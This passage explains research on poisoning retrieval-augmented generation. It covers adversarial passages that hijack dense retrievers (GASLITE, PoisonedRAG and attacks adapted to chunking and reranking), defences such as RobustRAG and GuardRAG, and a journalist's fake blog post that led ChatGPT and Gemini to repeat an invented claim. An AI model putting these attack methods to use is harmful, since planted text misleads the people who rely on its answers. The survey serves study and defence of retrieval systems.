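Vectors shorter than α stay the same, and longer ones shrink to length α. (The appendix of the 2023 paper prints this fraction upside down. With α at 1.75, the printed version would stretch a vector of length 3 to more than 5.) In the example above, clipping at 1.75 reduces the adversarial passage's score to 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, so the relevant passage ranks higher with its unchanged score of 1.2.

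| Maximum length for Contriever | Attack success | Top-20 accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| All vectors the same length | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Clipping the length of passage embeddings at 1.75 almost eliminated the attack and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. But the passages had been optimised for the unclipped retriever, so they relied on long embeddings, which clipping shortened. An attacker who knew about the limit would concentrate on the direction of the embeddings instead, and Zhong and colleagues did not report optimising new passages against the clipped retriever.

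### Retrievers that compare only direction

Many retrievers use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested five such retrievers and four that use the inner product. Their attack, GASLITE, also uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, but it averages the gradient over several variants of the passage and changes many tokens in each round.

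GASLITE also corrects an unrealistic assumption in the 2023 method, which optimises a list of tokens as if the retriever would receive exactly those tokens. An attacker can only insert text, which the retriever may split into different tokens. GASLITE discards any candidate whose tokens would change.

Each inserted passage began with a fixed negative statement. In the main test, the attacker targeted queries about one concept, such as Harry Potter, vaccines or mortgages, and could use half of the MS MARCO queries about it. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the passages on the other half, in a corpus of 8.8 million passages. In a broader test, the attacker used 100 passages to target queries on all subjects. An attack succeeded if an inserted passage reached the top ten results, a stricter standard than the top 20 used in the 2023 paper.

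| Top-10 attack success | Similarity | 10 passages, one concept | 100 passages, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Inner product | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO | Inner product | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| ANCE | Inner product | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| multi-qa-mpnet | Inner product | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 45.0% | 3.4% |
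| MiniLM | Cosine | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| all-mpnet | Cosine | 26.5% | 0.5% |

Retrievers that compare unit-length vectors therefore remain vulnerable, especially when the attacker targets a particular subject. GASLITE also outperformed the 2023 method. With one passage per concept, it succeeded on 42.6% of queries against E5, compared with 17.4% for the older attack. When the attacker knew the exact query, one GASLITE passage always ranked first on all nine retrievers.

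Broad attacks are harder under cosine similarity because one passage vector can't be close to queries that point in very different directions. If two queries are 60 degrees apart, a passage vector halfway between them is 30 degrees from each and has a cosine of 0.87 with both. If they are 120 degrees apart, no passage vector can have a cosine above 0.5 with both. Queries about one concept tend to lie close together, so a few passages can match them.

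Some models also crowd all their vectors into a narrow range of directions. Two random texts have a high cosine in E5 but not in MiniLM. Across the models, attacks tended to succeed more often when the vectors were more crowded. Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how well 100 ideal vectors would do in the broad test, whether or not any text could produce them. The result was 47.1% for E5, 81.1% for Arctic and 1.3% for MiniLM. The actual success rates on E5 and Arctic in the broad test are low partly because the right text is hard to find. A better search method could raise them, but MiniLM has much less room for such improvement.

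Newer retrievers look safer against the 2023 attack. In their 2026 study, Li and colleagues used a faster version of it to insert 50 passages into the Natural Questions corpus. The passages misled Contriever on 94.8% of queries, bge-m3 on 21.2%, Qwen3-Embedding-8B on 5.2% and a large GTE model on none. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the rates for bge-m3 and Qwen3 rose to 55.0% and 11.0%.

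These figures may reflect the attack as much as the retrievers. With ten passages aimed at a single concept, GASLITE reached 43.0% on the smallest Qwen3 embedding model and 53.5% on GTE-ModernBERT, a different GTE model from the one that resisted completely. The tests differ in model size and range of queries, so the gap does not measure how much stronger GASLITE is. Still, given the gap, a low success rate for the 2023 method is weak evidence that a retriever is safe.

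An attacker who targets a single known query may not need the retriever's weights. Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, started with a string of punctuation and changed one character at a time, keeping a change only if it raised the retriever's similarity score and the string contained no word from the query. After 50,000 attempts per query, the meaningless strings had a higher average cosine similarity than the best relevant passages in 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and retriever. Strings built against one retriever rarely worked on another. ColBERTv2 was more resistant, with relevant passages scoring higher than the strings on five of the seven datasets.

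### Filters for unnatural passages

Adversarial passages that read as gibberish should be easy to spot. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model, to calculate how likely each passage's wording was. This separated ten adversarial passages from genuine Wikipedia text almost perfectly. But they warned that attackers might learn to write more natural passages.

GASLITE tested this with the filter set to remove no genuine passages. The filter caught the standard adversarial passages, but versions designed to evade it kept most of their success against E5. A filter for unusually long vectors worked better. Against the fine-tuned Contriever, an attack designed to evade this second filter succeeded on only 9.6% of queries, compared with nearly 100% for the standard attack with no filter. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) likewise reports that simple filters for unnatural wording and unusual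 embeddings were not enough to stop a newer attack.

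## What the two weaknesses mean for retrieval-augmented generation

A RAG system can fail at two stages. The retriever may not find a passage with the answer, or the language model may draw a wrong answer from the passages it receives. Rare entities cause trouble mainly at the first stage. To cause a wrong answer, planted text has to be retrieved and then influence the model.

### When the retriever misses the evidence

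Suppose the retriever finds evidence for a share r of the questions, and the language model answers correctly with probability a when it has the evidence and b when it doesn't. The share of correct answers is then

r × a + (1 − r) × b

For questions about birthplaces, r was 25.4% with DPR and 75.3% with BM25. If the model is right 90% of the time with evidence and 10% of the time without it (both figures are invented), the results are

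DPR: 0.254 × 0.9 + 0.746 × 0.1 = 0.30

BM25: 0.753 × 0.9 + 0.247 × 0.1 = 0.70

The same language model would answer 30% of the questions correctly with one retriever and 70% with the other. Both figures are probably too high, because top-20 accuracy includes chance matches and many systems give the model fewer than 20 passages.

The gap between two retrievers equals the difference in r times (a − b), so a model that can answer most questions without retrieval loses little when retrieval is bad. With b at 70% instead of 10%, the model would get 75% right with DPR and 85% with BM25. But language models learn facts from their training text, so they are more likely to get a film star's birthplace right than Arve Furset's, which few texts mention. For rare entities, r and b are therefore both low, and the model often lacks the right passage and is unlikely to answer correctly without it. An operator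 can tell the model to say "I don't know" if the passages don't help, which replaces wrong answers with refusals but doesn't add correct ones.

### Predicting which entities a retriever will miss

Retrievers can also miss an entity when the query is about something related to it. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled Wikidata entities that have an English Wikipedia article. They queried for each entity using other entities that Wikidata links to it. For example, a retriever given Wikipedia's opening paragraph on Romanesque architecture should find the paragraph on a Romanesque church called St. Martin's. The retriever ranked that paragraph against 799 others about entities with no direct link to the query, and the search succeeded if the paragraph was in the top 50.

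Contriever succeeded in about 11% of such searches, little better than the 6.25% (50 out of 800) expected from a random ranking. EntityQuestions is an easier test in one respect, because its questions name the entity the passage is about.

A small statistical model could partly predict these failures by estimating an entity's success rate from its embedding alone. The estimates correlated with the measured rates at 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the retriever. An operator can therefore look for blind spots before anyone asks a question. Taghavi and colleagues built a repair system, ARGUS, that uses these estimates. When a document names an entity with an estimated success rate below 30%, ARGUS looks up two opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and adds copies of the document with this text attached. In another version, a language model works this text into a single copy.

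Across eight retrievers and three benchmarks, ARGUS raised nDCG, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 100, by an average of 3.4 points for the top five results and 4.5 points for the top ten. Choosing the right entities mattered: with the retriever bge-m3, ARGUS raised the score on one benchmark from 21.1 to 36.2. Adding text for every entity raised it to 31.4, and adding random paragraphs raised it to 21.7. However, ARGUS needs a reference text about each entity, and the rarest entities may not have one. The gains are in ranking, and their effect on answers depends on what the language model already knows.

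### The two conditions for a harmful passage

Zhong and colleagues measured only retrieval, not whether the planted passages would change a language model's answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) stated two conditions for changing an answer. The retriever must return the planted text for the question (the retrieval condition), and the text must lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer (the generation condition). They write each text in two parts, one that resembles the question and one that asserts the false answer.

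They compared this with simpler attacks and with the 2023 method. Each attack planted five texts per question. The retriever, Contriever, passed its top five passages to the language model PaLM 2. The table gives the results for 100 target questions from Natural Questions.

| Planted text | Share of the top five | Model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
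| Passages from the 2023 attack | 99% | 1% |
| A false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown to attacker | 96% | 97% |

The 2023 passages almost always reached the model but almost never produced the attacker's chosen answer, because they were gibberish. They could still do harm by filling the top five results and pushing out the genuine passages. The model would then have only what it learned in training, as if the retriever had missed the evidence. Zou and colleagues' success measure misses this harm because it counts only answers that match the attacker's.

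The false statements worked on 69% of questions without any text added to attract the retriever. On HotpotQA, they worked on all 100 questions. A plain false claim about the right subject may therefore be enough.

PoisonedRAG's 97% comes from a severe test in which the model usually received no genuine passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

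### Chunking and reranking

Many RAG systems cut documents into short pieces, called chunks, before computing embeddings, and then use a second model, called a reranker, to select the best of the retrieved chunks. The reranker reads the question together with each chunk.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these steps stopped most existing attacks. They tested three attacks on three datasets with six language models. Attack success rates fell from between 84% and 96% with a retriever alone to between 12% and 37% with chunking and reranking. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on Natural Questions.

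| Attack success | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| Attack adapted to both steps | 92.8% | 92.2% |

Chunking can separate the part of a document that gets it retrieved from the part that contains the false claim. With chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk from a planted document typically kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question. Rerankers also give higher scores to text that answers the question directly, and text can have a high embedding similarity without doing so.

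Nie and colleagues then designed an attack in which a planted document still works after a system has divided and reranked it. The attack succeeded in 89% to 96% of cases across all the datasets and models. The attacker used openly available models of a similar type and did not need the target system's weights. Four existing defences lowered the success rate only to between 65% and 86%.

Chunking and reranking therefore protect against attackers who haven't planned for them, but even that protection may be weaker for short texts. PoisonedRAG's original false statements were about 30 words long, so one could fit with the question in a single 512-character chunk.

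### RobustRAG

Danqi Chen and Zexuan Zhong also co-wrote *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which presents RobustRAG, a defence that assumes the attacker has already got past the retriever. RobustRAG splits the passages into groups, by default of one passage each, has the language model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers. A planted passage can influence only the answer from its own group.

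Suppose an attacker gets one passage into the top ten for "Where was Arve Furset born?" It pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage and leaves nine. The model answers ten times, once from each passage. Say that six genuine passages lead to "Askvoll", three lead to "I don't know", and the planted one leads to "Bergen". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from these answers and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It discards every keyword whose count is below

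min(0.2 × n, 3)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". Here n is 7 and the threshold is 1.4, so "Bergen", with a count of 1, drops out, while "Askvoll", with 6, stays. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. A second version of RobustRAG, meant for longer answers, adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word on the basis of the different passages.

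For some questions, this design can guarantee a correct answer whatever the tenth passage contains. A program uses the nine genuine passages to work out which sets of keywords could survive for any possible tenth passage. If one genuine answer also mentioned Bergen, for example as a place where Furset had performed, the attacker could raise the count for "Bergen" to 2 and keep it among the keywords. The program would then generate the final answer both with and without "Bergen" and certify the question only if both answers were correct. Certified accuracy is the share of questions certified this way.

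The table shows results for the keyword version with Llama 2 7B. RealtimeQA consists of news questions. Another language model scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

| | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 2% | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 10% | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

On short questions, RobustRAG lowered this model's ordinary accuracy little or not at all. The largest drop on these questions was seven percentage points, for the word-probability version with another model, Mistral 7B. The keyword method, which loses information in longer texts, did more harm to biographies. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

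Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and results against actual attacks were better. With one PoisonedRAG text among ten passages, ordinary RAG with Llama 2 gave the attacker's answer to 76% of the RealtimeQA questions, while the keyword version of RobustRAG did so for 11%.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and every detail of the defence. But it assumes that only one of the ten passages is malicious, and it covers only questions for which the genuine passages agree well enough. Certified accuracy falls as the number of malicious passages rises and reaches zero at five out of ten. The guarantee doesn't help when the retriever misses relevant evidence.

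### Later defences

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that RobustRAG's assumptions are often unrealistic. RobustRAG needs many retrieved passages that can each answer the question on their own, and it runs the language model once for each group of passages. They moved the defence to the retriever instead. RAGPart divides each document into fragments and averages the embeddings of different combinations, which dilutes the effect of an adversarial fragment. RAGMask hides short stretches of a retrieved document one at a time. If hiding a stretch sharply lowers the document's similarity to the query, RAGMask removes that stretch and ranks the document again. In tests on two datasets and four retrievers, planted documents reached the top results less often with either method.

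*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of planted passages. Texts written to support the same false answer tend to resemble one another. In 896 of 900 test cases, the planted passages were closer to each other than to the genuine ones. The method retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and groups the rest by similarity. It then deletes the group of three or more passages with the highest suspicion score. The score is higher for groups that are larger, more relevant to the question, and made up of more similar passages.

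With five planted passages per question, the attacks succeeded against GuardRAG in 0.8% to 16.2% of cases on average, depending on the attack and dataset. GuardRAG also wrongly removed up to 10% of the genuine passages. It thus works against five planted passages, where RobustRAG has no guarantee. RobustRAG, however, works against a single planted passage, which GuardRAG leaves in place because it never removes a group of fewer than three. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because they come from different models, retrievers and numbers of planted passages.

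The two defences treat agreement between passages in opposite ways. RobustRAG favours an answer that many passages support, while GuardRAG flags passages that are too similar. Honest agreement can be hard to distinguish from an attack, as tests of a method called TRACE show. TRACE, described by Yan-Lun Chen, Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, identifies the words in each passage that most influence the language model's answer and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several passages. It raised false alarms in 13% of tests without an attack, but the rate was 39% for 17 questions on which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer.

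### Why rare entities may be harder to protect

Defences that rely on agreement between passages probably help least for rare entities, because few passages describe them. This is an inference from how the methods work, not a measured result.

With n answers, RobustRAG drops a keyword that appears in only one of them if 0.2 × n is greater than 1, which requires at least six answers. If one passage is planted, at least five genuine passages must therefore produce an answer. The example above has six passages that give Furset's birthplace, which is optimistic. If only one genuine passage gives it, n is 2 and the threshold is 0.4, so both "Askvoll" and "Bergen" remain and the model has to choose between them. Other settings would not solve this, since one genuine passage and one planted passage carry equal weight. As Xiang and colleagues point out, a robust answer is possible only if the useful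 passages outnumber the malicious ones.

A dense retriever could miss the one genuine passage, which would leave the planted text as the only evidence. RAGMask might also have trouble with rare entities. Much of the similarity between the query and a genuine passage about Furset may come from his name, and RAGMask could wrongly flag the name as an adversarial insertion.

### A planted blog post

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that an invented claim on an obscure subject could reach widely used AI systems. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he described how a fake blog post he had written led these systems to tell users that he could eat more hot dogs than any other tech journalist. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews among the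 systems that repeated the invented facts.

Unlike the adversarial passages of 2023, which were gibberish optimised to appear for unrelated questions, Germain's post was ordinary prose on a single subject. A filter for unlikely wording would therefore probably not remove it. The post met the generation condition by stating the answer, and it probably met the retrieval condition because almost nobody else had written about tech journalists who eat hot dogs. The case does not show that dense retrieval was at fault, because the companies do not publish how their systems choose web pages.

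Gizmodo reported that both companies' systems later stopped repeating the claim. Google's AI Overview instead gave the answer that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. Its answers to follow-up questions included the fact that fabricated blog posts had led AI systems to name one. Coverage of the hoax may therefore have supplied the competing evidence that was missing at first, but a false claim about an obscure person would rarely attract such coverage.
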